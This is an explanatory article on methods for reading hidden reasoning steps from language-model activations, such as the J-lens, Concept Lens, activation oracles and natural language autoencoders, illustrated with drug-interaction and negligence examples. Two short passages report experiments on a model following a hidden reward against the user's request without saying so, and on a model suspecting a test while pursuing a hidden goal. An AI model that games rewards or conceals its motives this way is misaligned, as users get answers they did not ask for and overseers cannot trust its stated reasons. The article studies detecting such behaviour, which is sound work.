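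The table below shows the share of readouts that returned the less common color for objects with a strong color preference. In the second column, the prompt offered both colors. In the third, the model saw a few examples and continued the text freely. The last column applies a correction called BALOR.

| Model | Choice of two colors | Free continuation | Choice of two, with BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|
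| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 5% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 14% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 11% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 18% | 73% |

Random guessing between two colors would score 50%, so the uncorrected method did worse than chance in all four models. The free continuations scored even lower, and that format is closer to how researchers look for a step whose name they don't know.

BALOR runs the second prompt again with the plain word "broccoli" in place of "x", to measure what the model would answer without the activation. If $l$ stands for the scores with the activation inserted and $l^*$ for those with the plain word, the corrected scores are

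$$(1 + \alpha)\,l - \alpha\,l^*,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the activation gives green 5 and purple 4, and the plain word gives green 5 and purple 2. With $\alpha = 1$, green stays at 5 and purple rises to 6, so the readout changes to purple.

However, the correction can make purple win even when the inserted activation adds no support for it. Suppose the activation gives green 3 and purple 2, with purple's score no higher than it was for the plain word. The corrected scores are then 1 for green and 2 for purple. This could happen if inserting an activation merely lowered the model's confidence that it was dealing with broccoli. Interpreting the last column requires knowing how often BALOR returns "purple" for the activation of an ordinary broccoli.

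Later work also supports the caveat from Ghandeharioun and colleagues about added information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions of activations often reflected the world knowledge of the model writing them. It also reported strong results on a common type of test without any access to the internals of the model under study. In Patchscopes, a model usually describes its own activations, but its later layers could still supply "CYP3A4" for any activation that holds clarithromycin's name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends checking each description against the activation it came from.

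### When the bridge is there but the facts don't combine

A readout can also identify the bridge entity correctly when the model fails to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* studied this in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data included every fact by itself, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question. The trained model answered new two-hop questions reliably if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance, although the lower layers had formed the bridge entity correctly.

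The explanation is that the two kinds of training teach the upper layers different things. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers already retrieve the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the bridge, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they have never done for a fact that appeared in training only on its own. In a test of this explanation, the upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four, so that the same layers handled both hops. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question during training, and to 84% when neither fact had. On sentences built from Wikidata, the corresponding figures were 79% and 66%.

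*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result with facts in ordinary language. The models answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly but still failed to combine the facts. The researchers tried nine ways of adding composed facts to the training data, which helped with new questions about people who had appeared in such examples, but never with questions about people who hadn't.

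The problem also exists in large pretrained models. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that, on four tasks, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 72% of the compositions whose individual hops it could do, and the 405-billion-parameter version failed on 39%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which can write out reasoning before it answers, still failed on 18%.

A model might therefore have learned that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, but still not connect these facts. The connection would be easiest for drug pairs that medical texts discuss together. For a rarely discussed pair, a readout may correctly find "CYP3A4" even though the model gives the wrong advice.

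### The errors on the three examples

In the simvastatin example, the hidden step can go undetected because it has no fixed name. Suppose the logit lens gives a probability of 5% to each of eight words for the interaction's effect, such as "slower", "reduced" and "higher". A filler word with 10% would rank above all of them, even though together they have 40%. Patchscopes can write "the body clears the drug more slowly", but a scorer who searches for "reduced clearance" would count that as a failure.

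Searching for ordinary words instead invites false alarms. If a word like "slower" turned up by chance in 5% of continuations, and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one hit in Biran and colleagues' 96 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.95^{96} \approx 99\%.$$

It would be about 1% for a name that turns up by chance once in 10,000 continuations. The scoring rule is tolerable for a name like John Lennon but would be useless for a mechanism.

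Adapting the purple broccoli example, a researcher could test for associations here by stating in the question that an invented version of clarithromycin speeds up CYP3A4. If the model answers that simvastatin levels fall but Patchscopes returns "inhibits the enzyme", the description probably comes from the usual association rather than from the step behind the answer.

With metformin, the logit lens could miss the comparison because no word corresponds to it. Suppose the activation contains a component $a\,v$, where $v$ is a direction for "below the cut-off" and $a$ is the output of the earlier unit, $\max(0, 30 - x)$. Leaving aside the final rescaling, this component changes the score of token $t$ by

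$$a\,(v \cdot w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. If $v \cdot w_t$ is about the same for every token, the ranking doesn't change at all, yet later layers can still read $v$ and use it. Patchscopes passes the component through those later layers, but a prompt that asks for a name and a description gives them little reason to state a comparison.

A false alarm in the metformin example could occur because "30" appears elsewhere in the patient's notes or because medical texts link metformin with 30. To check for the second cause, a researcher could tell the model that a hospital stops metformin below an eGFR of 40 and ask about a patient with an eGFR of 35. If the model advises stopping because of the hospital's rule but the readout returns "30", the readout has shown the familiar cut-off instead of the one the model applied.

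In the barge case, the activations after the sentence about the weather might represent the chance of an accident, and those after the sentence about the bargee's wages might represent the cost of keeping him aboard. If the model weighs the two only at the end of the question, a readout at any earlier point will find no judgement. A readout at the end may find only "yes", which answers "Was the owner negligent?" but doesn't show how the model reached that answer. Patchscopes might also describe the owner as careless because stories about unattended barges that sink usually end in blame. If giving the bargee a genuine excuse changes the model's verdict but not this description, the readout isn't tracking the judgement.

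## What does the Jacobian lens recover, and what does it miss?

The logit lens can miss the comparison in the metformin example even if later layers turn it into advice to stop the drug. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for those later layers. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

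### From derivatives to words

Suppose a researcher makes a small change to $h_{\ell,t}$, the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final-layer activations at that position and at later ones will change as well. The Jacobian $D_\ell(t, t')$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes the change at position $t'$. In a single prompt, it mixes what a concept generally disposes the model to say with the particular use this prompt makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general disposition, so they averaged over positions and over 1,000 sequences of text resembling the model's training data:

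$$J_\ell = \text{mean of } D_\ell(t, t') \text{ over all sequences and all pairs with } t' \geq t.$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step (with the activation now written as a column):

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result ranks every token by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say it, now or later, across many contexts.

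Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because each layer adds to the activation, the Jacobian for the same position is

$$I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{\ell' \geq \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'}).$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity term $I$ and drops the rest, which causes little error near the last layer but can cause a lot in earlier layers. It also ignores the effect on later positions, which depends entirely on attention.

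In the metformin example, the component $a\,v$, which encodes "below the cut-off", changed the logit lens's score for token $t$ by $a\,(v \cdot w_t)$. With the J-lens, again leaving aside the rescaling, the change is

$$a\,(J_\ell v) \cdot w_t.$$

If later layers usually turn $v$ into words like "stop" or "avoid", those words can rise in the ranking even though $v$ itself doesn't point towards them.

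Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts whose hidden step was a known one-token word. The J-lens did best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. On a prompt with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" only in the upper layers, and the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the model. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to give the answer instead of the hidden step.

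### Swapping a spider for an ant

Each token has its own J-lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Researchers can use these vectors to change an activation as well as to read it. To exchange concept $a$ for concept $b$, they find the coefficients $c_a$ and $c_b$ with which the two vectors best fit the activation, then swap them. The new activation is

$$h + (c_a - c_b)(v_b - v_a).$$

If an activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swapped version contains 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The swap doesn't change anything outside the plane of the two vectors. This makes it more selective than ordinary activation patching, which replaces the whole activation.

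One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing this hidden step with "ant" at every position changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 two-hop questions, the hidden step was replaced each time with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the new step in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

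The vector for "spider" might include some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared the layers where swapping the step worked with those where swapping the answer worked. Swapping the step took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which supports the view that the model uses the step before it has the answer.

They also tested whether the J-lens had found the part of the activation that affects the model's answers. For each hidden step, such as China, they built a probe without the J-lens by averaging activations from prompts that implied China in different ways and subtracting the average for all the steps. They then split the probe into a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights and a remainder. They call the set of points that such short sums can reach J-space. The J-space part typically explained only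 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but it accounted for most of the probe's effect on the answers to 90 two-hop questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the J-space coordinates fixed also keeps the original country there, so the model receives conflicting information. The 6% shows which part has more influence when the two conflict, but doesn't show whether the remainder could support the step if the J-space held no country.

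These results are good evidence that the model uses the hidden step, a claim most readouts can't test. But the cases were favorable, because every hidden step in the 50 questions was a single token. Two smaller experiments involve steps closer to those in medicine and law.

One experiment used the calculation $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors included those for 21, 42 and 49, as well as one for "doubled", which is an operation rather than an entity. Swapping the "doubled" vector for the "tripled" one changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is $21 \times 3 + 7$. Swapping the vector for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition appears to take place outside the J-space. The lens can therefore detect some steps of a calculation and miss others.

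In the other experiment, the model read that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat it or switch to B. The prompt named both strategies, but the lens returned words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for these words reversed the choice in both versions. In the barge case, the lens would similarly have to show which verdict the model favored when the question mentioned both, but that judgement depends on many facts instead of just one.

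### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A concept can appear in the J-lens even when the model doesn't need it there for its answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The lens returned the language's name about equally often in all four tasks. Replacing Spanish with French inside the model changed the language it named. It also changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

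The pattern was similar across eight passages. The researchers applied the swap only to the words of the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the unaltered passage when it continued the text. Even so, the experiment shows that finding "Spanish" isn't enough to predict whether changing it will change the output.

It is harder to detect when the lens misses something the model is tracking. When a model continues a text with a fixed line width, it has to keep some track of how many characters the current line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break either.

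The numbers appeared in the lens only when answering the question required them. When asked about one passage's line length, the model answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at 20 positions. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", or "S" after the swap, and the lens showed numbers at more positions still. The pattern held across eleven passages.

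Gurnee and colleagues explain this by distinguishing flexible from automatic processing. On their account, a concept enters the J-space when the model has to make it available for whatever operation the prompt calls for, while routine operations can bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic". Under that definition, calling a comparison automatic would only restate that it didn't need the J-space, without explaining why.

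A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output. The most severe version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that includes medicine and law, barely changed, so a model may be able to answer many exam questions without the kind of step the lens can find. Removing the vectors hurt performance on mathematical word problems much less when the model could write out its reasoning.

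Numbers were a weak point in another experiment, which tested whether the same swap would work for several questions. If the vector for France represents the country in general, replacing it with the vector for China should correctly change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The researchers tried 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. Only 76 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did.

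Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For numbers, the model may have done the calculation outside the J-space, or it may have represented small numbers in a way that doesn't match the vectors for their names. But number vectors can affect the answer. When the researchers swapped 21 for 63 in the calculation with 21 and 42, the most likely answer became 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$.

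### What this suggests for a laboratory cut-off

The line-break experiment, like the metformin example, involves comparing a quantity with a limit. It suggests that a model could check an eGFR of 28 against the cut-off without either "30" or "below" appearing in the J-lens. It also suggests that asking about the cut-off could make the number appear in the lens when it otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who wants to know how the model answers "Can this patient take metformin?" should therefore read the activations from that question, not from one that mentions a threshold.

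It doesn't establish that the model handles laboratory cut-offs this way. Line breaks are very common in training text, and the model has to count the characters itself, whereas the eGFR rule is much rarer and the prompt gives the value. Metformin advice can also depend on whether the patient already takes the drug, so the model may need the comparison for a further step. On Gurnee and colleagues' account, that would make the comparison more likely to appear in the J-space.

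The paper's closest example to a clinical cut-off is a prompt in which someone has taken either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller, and reports that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the person had asked for anything, the lens's top words included "safely" and "safe" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. In the same model before it was trained as an assistant, the readout for both doses was "pain", "now" and "feels".

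The lens can therefore recover a verdict on a dose even if it doesn't recover the limit. However, 8,000 mg is such a large overdose that the model could have classed it as unsafe without comparing it with the limit. Doses just above and below the limit would test this better. A researcher could also replace "unsafe" with "safe" and see whether the advice changed, which would test whether the advice depends on the verdict.

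### Why averaging can blur a threshold

The lens has a more general difficulty with cut-offs, which becomes clearer from the mathematics. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what an average of derivatives actually measures. They write $f_\ell(h)$ for the average of the present and future final-layer activations that follow from an activation $h$. The best linear approximation to this function, judged by squared error, has the slope

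$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f_\ell(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

An identity due to the statistician Charles Stein shows that if $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian equals this slope:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial h}\right] = W^*.$$

If activations were Gaussian, the J-lens would give the best linear estimate of how an activation affects the model's later states. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, which introduces some error. Even the best linear estimate would miss the nonlinear part of the effect.

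A cut-off is a severe case of the second problem. Suppose an activation contains the patient's eGFR, $x$, and a later layer raises the score for "stop" by

$$\max(0,\; 30 - x).$$

The slope is $-1$ below 30 and $0$ above it. If $x$ is below 30 in 5% of the examples used for averaging, the average slope is $-0.05$. The lens would then raise the score for "stop" by 0.2 both when the eGFR falls from 32 to 28 and when it falls from 92 to 88. In the model itself, the first change raises the score by 2 and the second has no effect.

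This problem affects the layers before the model makes the comparison. After that, the activation holds the result as a separate component, and the lens has a better chance of finding it. Even then, a pathway active only in clinical text might contribute little to an average over 1,000 general passages. Computing the average over medical notes instead would be one way to check.

Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they shrink towards the final layer. They suggest this explains why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether those layers contain little that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Large errors make a failure of the lens more plausible, but they don't show that the early layers contain anything the model could put into words.

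Gurnee and colleagues also have evidence, obtained without the J-lens, that the model itself changes at about that depth. They fed Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one word's input vector was a blend of the vectors for two countries. The activations in early layers roughly followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they were close to those for one country or the other.

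Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions make up most of the total size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbors, where the model is preparing the next word. Others involve positions that affect many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones. They kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, expecting the rest to be noise, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a hidden concept ranked in the lens's top ten. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.71 to 22.14, but the count for two-hop questions fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35.

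Even the higher average may only mean that the lens found the same concepts in more places. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. So far, it gives little reason to expect filtering to help with a question about a drug interaction, which resembles the two-hop questions more than it does the other tasks.

### Words without structure

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it works less well for concepts whose names span several tokens. When the hidden step was photosynthesis, the best it produced was "phot". It would probably reduce "CYP3A4" to a fragment as well. On 126 two-hop questions whose hidden steps were one to four tokens long, its success fell sharply as the name got longer. Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer words and phrases, but the standard lens can't return "reduced clearance" as a unit.

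The lens may also spread a concept's score thinly over many tokens, even if the model represents it as a single direction, so filler words can outrank the concept, as they can in the logit lens. Some properties hardly appear in the ranking at all. In one experiment, a past-tense sentence moved a tense probe by about six standard deviations, which showed that the model had encoded the tense, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

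Even when the right words appear, the lens doesn't show how they are related. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show that the spider has the legs or that there are eight of them. For a drug interaction, a list with "simvastatin", "clarithromycin" and "inhibits" would look the same whichever drug inhibited the other's breakdown. In the barge case, "excuse" could appear whether the model had accepted or rejected the bargee's excuse.

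This lack of structure mattered when Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated investigator, a language model that had to judge claims about what another model was representing. One case included the claim that the model had registered achieving a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator found suggestive but inconclusive. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 on that case with the lens and 10.0 with a method that writes descriptions of activations. The comparison was biased toward the second method, because its earlier findings had supplied the correct answers. The two methods performed about equally well on four of the six cases.

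Some readouts make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without one-token names or content that people fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often they occur. An unintelligible readout from a question about simvastatin therefore wouldn't be evidence that the model had skipped the mechanism.

The coordinate swap can recover some information the list leaves out. If the lens returns "inhibits" for the question about clarithromycin and simvastatin, a researcher could swap it for "induces", the term for a drug that increases an enzyme's activity. If the model uses the direction of the effect, it should then warn that the statin may not work well enough, instead of warning about muscle damage. If the warning stays the same, the model may have memorised the dangerous pair, or it may represent the inhibition in a form that the vector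 for "inhibits" doesn't capture.

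## Can a phrase or description be read from an activation?

The J-lens has one vector per token, so an obvious way to look for a phrase is to add the vectors of its tokens. This fails because addition ignores order:

$$v_{\text{black}} + v_{\text{hole}} = v_{\text{hole}} + v_{\text{black}}.$$

Adding word vectors gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same sum, and averaging has the same defect. Unlike "black coffee", "black hole" also has a meaning that its words don't have separately. Reading a phrase therefore requires a vector for the whole phrase. It also requires a way to search the possible phrases, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences.

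### From a first token to a phrase

Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, uses the model under study for both tasks. For example, when a prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the answer is "event horizon" and the hidden step is "black hole".

Concept Lens starts with the J-lens ranking for the activation, takes tokens from the top 100, and treats each as the possible start of a phrase. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, the token "black" ranks eighth at layer 24. The method puts the original prompt into a template stating that the model will think of a concept while reading, adds "black", and lets the model continue. A candidate can have at most four tokens, and the method keeps up to 25 candidates per layer.

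Each candidate $C$ then goes into a second template, the carrier prompt. This tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about Paris never changes, so any difference in its activations must come from the candidate. The method subtracts the average activation $\mu_t$ at each position $t$ and combines what is left:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big).$$

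The researchers set the weights $\alpha_t$ beforehand on 300 one-token words, for which J-lens vectors already exist.

The last step compares the candidate with the original activation $h$. If both come from the same layer, the ranking follows

$$\cos\big(\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\; \text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Phrases and single tokens get scores on the same scale, so "black hole" can be ranked against the whole vocabulary. The score doesn't depend on how readily the model wrote the phrase.

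To check the carrier prompt, the researchers split 500 one-token words in two ("air" and "port" for "airport") and found the word whose J-lens vector was closest to the derived vector. It was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 23.4% to 66.8% when they averaged the vectors of the two fragments instead. The test only covers words that the model already treats as units, and it may not treat "reduced clearance" as one.

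### Finding the phrase is harder than ranking it

The main test ran five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 clozes, which are sentences with the ending left out. GPT-5.5 wrote the clozes from concepts and answers that the researchers supplied. Every hidden concept was two to four tokens long. About 17% were abstract concepts, processes or properties, and nearly as many were people, but the published results don't separate the two groups.

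A cloze counted as a success if its concept reached the top ten at any layer in a wide middle band (layers 4 to 29 of 32 in the smallest model). This criterion is generous, although a shuffled ranking would meet it less than 0.1% of the time. The average success rate was 36.6% with the J-lens, 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant meant to work better in early layers, and 21.7% with Template Lens, which scores a fixed list of phrases.

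The table gives the results for the J-lens version.

| Model | Right phrase among the candidates | Right phrase in the top ten | In the top ten when the researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 91.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 83.3% |

Most of Concept Lens's failures come from its search for candidate phrases. It can't rank a phrase it never proposed, so the first column is an upper limit on the second. In Qwen3.6 27B, the search missed about 70% of the targets, and the ranking lost another 7 percentage points. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, success rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%.

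That is fairly useful to somebody who already has a step in mind and can supply the phrase. They may have to supply it, because the search stops at four tokens and "failure to take reasonable care" has five words. "Reduced clearance of simvastatin" probably exceeds the limit too, since a tokenizer is likely to split the drug's name.

A high rank for a supplied phrase means little unless similar phrases rank lower. "Reduced clearance" has to rank above "reduced absorption", and "reasonable care" above "reasonable doubt". The researchers tested 37 pairs of phrases that shared a first token, so that token alone could not separate them. They counted a pair as separated if each prompt favored its own phrase. The method separated 26 pairs in Qwen3.6 27B and 25 in Llama 3.3 70B, so roughly three in ten failed in each model.

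### The activation or the prompt?

Another weakness of the candidate search is that the model rereads the prompt while proposing phrases, so it can solve the puzzle a second time. In a test with the R-lens version, the researchers removed the first-token clue and had each model propose phrases from the prompt alone. The models still found 43.0% to 70.6% of the targets. In Qwen3.6 27B, this worked better than searching with the clue (61.7% against 43.0%). A correct candidate is therefore no evidence about the activation, and all such evidence has to come from the score.

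One comparison suggests that the score adds little in larger models. For targets that the prompt-only search had found, the researchers compared ranking phrases by the score with ranking them by their likelihood as a continuation of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score put 98.3% of the targets in the top ten, against 70.6% for likelihood. In the three largest models, the score led by only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points, even though it could use the best of many layers and likelihood gave only one ranking. However, the choice of targets favors likelihood, because the model had already produced each of them from the prompt.

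A better test keeps the candidates and their vectors fixed and changes only the activation. The researchers took pairs of prompts that ask for the same relation but have different hidden concepts, and scored each prompt's target against the other prompt's activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 60.5% to 3.9%, and the other four models showed similar drops. So the score depends on the activation. It is less clear whether the score detects the inferred step. "Black hole" might rank highly just because the activation encodes the description of strong gravity, and comparing two prompts about different subjects can't separate these explanations.

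The researchers also removed the vector for each prompt's own concept from the last few positions and added the vector for its partner's concept. The partner's answer then entered the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten, compared with at most 1.6% when they added a random vector. This is decent evidence that the vectors affect the answer. But the vector for "black hole" might contain some of "event horizon" and so promote that answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this in the spider example, but the phrase experiment has no such check.

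The example closest to a legal judgement involves two short logic problems, one of which contradicts itself. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. At layer 17, Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements" for the inconsistent problem and "youngest person" for the other. No single token could have expressed the first phrase. If the readout is right, the model encoded the contradiction but did not use it in its answer. However, this is a single chosen example, and a model that rereads the problem to propose phrases could detect the contradiction at that point.

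### Fixed lists and trained phrase readers

Template Lens and Oracle Lens are both extensions of the J-lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Template Lens prepares a vector for every phrase on a list. For each phrase $w$, a language model writes passages that naturally lead up to it (200 of them in the comparison with Concept Lens), and the researcher records the activation at the end of each. If $\mu_w$ is the average for that phrase, $\mu$ the average for all phrases and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the vector is

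$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

The phrase list limits which concepts the method can read. The original 12,800 phrases included only 10.8% of the hidden concepts in the cloze test, and a list three times as long included 25.7%. A pharmacologist who wants to distinguish among reduced clearance, reduced absorption and a few other mechanisms could avoid this problem by writing the whole list by hand. Template Lens vectors also offer only a weak test of whether the model uses a step, because swapping them replaced the original answer with the partner's in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials.

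Oracle Lens works without a list by training one model to write phrases from an activation and another to turn phrases back into vectors. Training takes an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours for a single layer of Qwen3.6 27B, while calibrating Concept Lens for 52 layers takes about 0.1. When both methods read layer 44 of that model, Oracle Lens mentioned the hidden concept in 2.17% of clozes, compared with 1.08% for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 2.79% with the R-lens. Layer 44 lies just before the layers where first tokens become readable, so these low figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

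### Decoders that write free text

A description such as "the owner could cheaply have kept somebody aboard" is longer than any phrase on these lists. SelfIE (2024) gets such descriptions much as Patchscopes does, from a copy of the model with no extra training. LatentQA (2024) trains the copy to answer questions about activations. In its training conversations, an assistant follows hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. The copy receives activations from the conversation and has to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"

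Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the decoder predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. The decoder, which they call an activation oracle, receives each activation $v$ at a placeholder in its prompt, where it joins the decoder's own activation $h$:

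$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v$ but not its length. A researcher can then ask "Does the model expect simvastatin levels to rise?" instead of searching for a word.

The main doubt about such decoders is that they may only recover the input text from the activation and answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* introduced a test for this called PersonaQA. Researchers teach the target model invented facts about fictional people, then show it only a name. The facts aren't in the text, so a decoder that only recovers the text can't supply them. Decoders trained with LatentQA did not perform statistically significantly better than chance.

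Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 fictional people. They trained each oracle on the original model and applied it to a copy that had learned the facts about these people. The oracles answered 35% of open-ended questions correctly for Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% for the open models, where an untrained decoder answered about 5%. The oracles therefore read something that isn't in the text. They also missed most of what the open models had learned, since those models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the same people. An oracle rarely indicates that it has missed something, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when it has little information.

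*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the problems to the LatentQA conversations and the task of predicting neighboring words, both used in training. It proposes using better conversations, text written by the target model, and activations from several layers at once.

### Descriptions that have to reproduce the activation

These decoders learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided that requirement. Their method trains two copies of the target model. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

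$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2.$$

According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, this indirect method is used because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether a description is right. In the finished systems, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

However, reconstruction is a weak test of whether the model has taken a particular step. Before the main training, the two copies train on summaries of the input text, and this alone is enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance. The reconstructor also consists of the target model's early and middle layers, so if a description mentions only that a patient on simvastatin has started clarithromycin, the reconstructor may infer the reduced clearance itself. Leaving the mechanism out of the description would then barely worsen the reconstruction, and adding it when the original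 activation didn't contain it might barely worsen it either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false statements about the input, which they call confabulation. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat throughout training. In one case, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones. True statements were also more likely to recur at neighboring tokens. Deleting them hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for judging individual statements.

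The resulting advice, to trust themes more than details, is hard to apply in medicine and law because the reasoning steps that matter there are details. A description could mention "drug interaction" or "negligence" whether or not the model had inferred "reduced clearance" or "the owner was careless." The researchers could also check only statements about the input text. They had no comparable way to measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's own reasoning.

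Their best evidence on reasoning comes from editing descriptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model uses before choosing. But an edit adds content, so it could work even if the original description was partly a guess.

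### Telling the model's step from the decoder's guess

Suppose a decoder returns "reduced clearance of simvastatin" for the question about clarithromycin. The phrase is correct pharmacology, but the decoder could have supplied it from the names of the two drugs.

The easiest control is to give the decoder the question as plain text, without the activation, and count how often it still writes the phrase. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* describes a stricter version, in which one model reconstructs the input text from the activation and an ordinary language model answers from that reconstruction. If the ordinary model mentions reduced clearance as often as the decoder does, the decoder's description adds no evidence that the target model inferred this.

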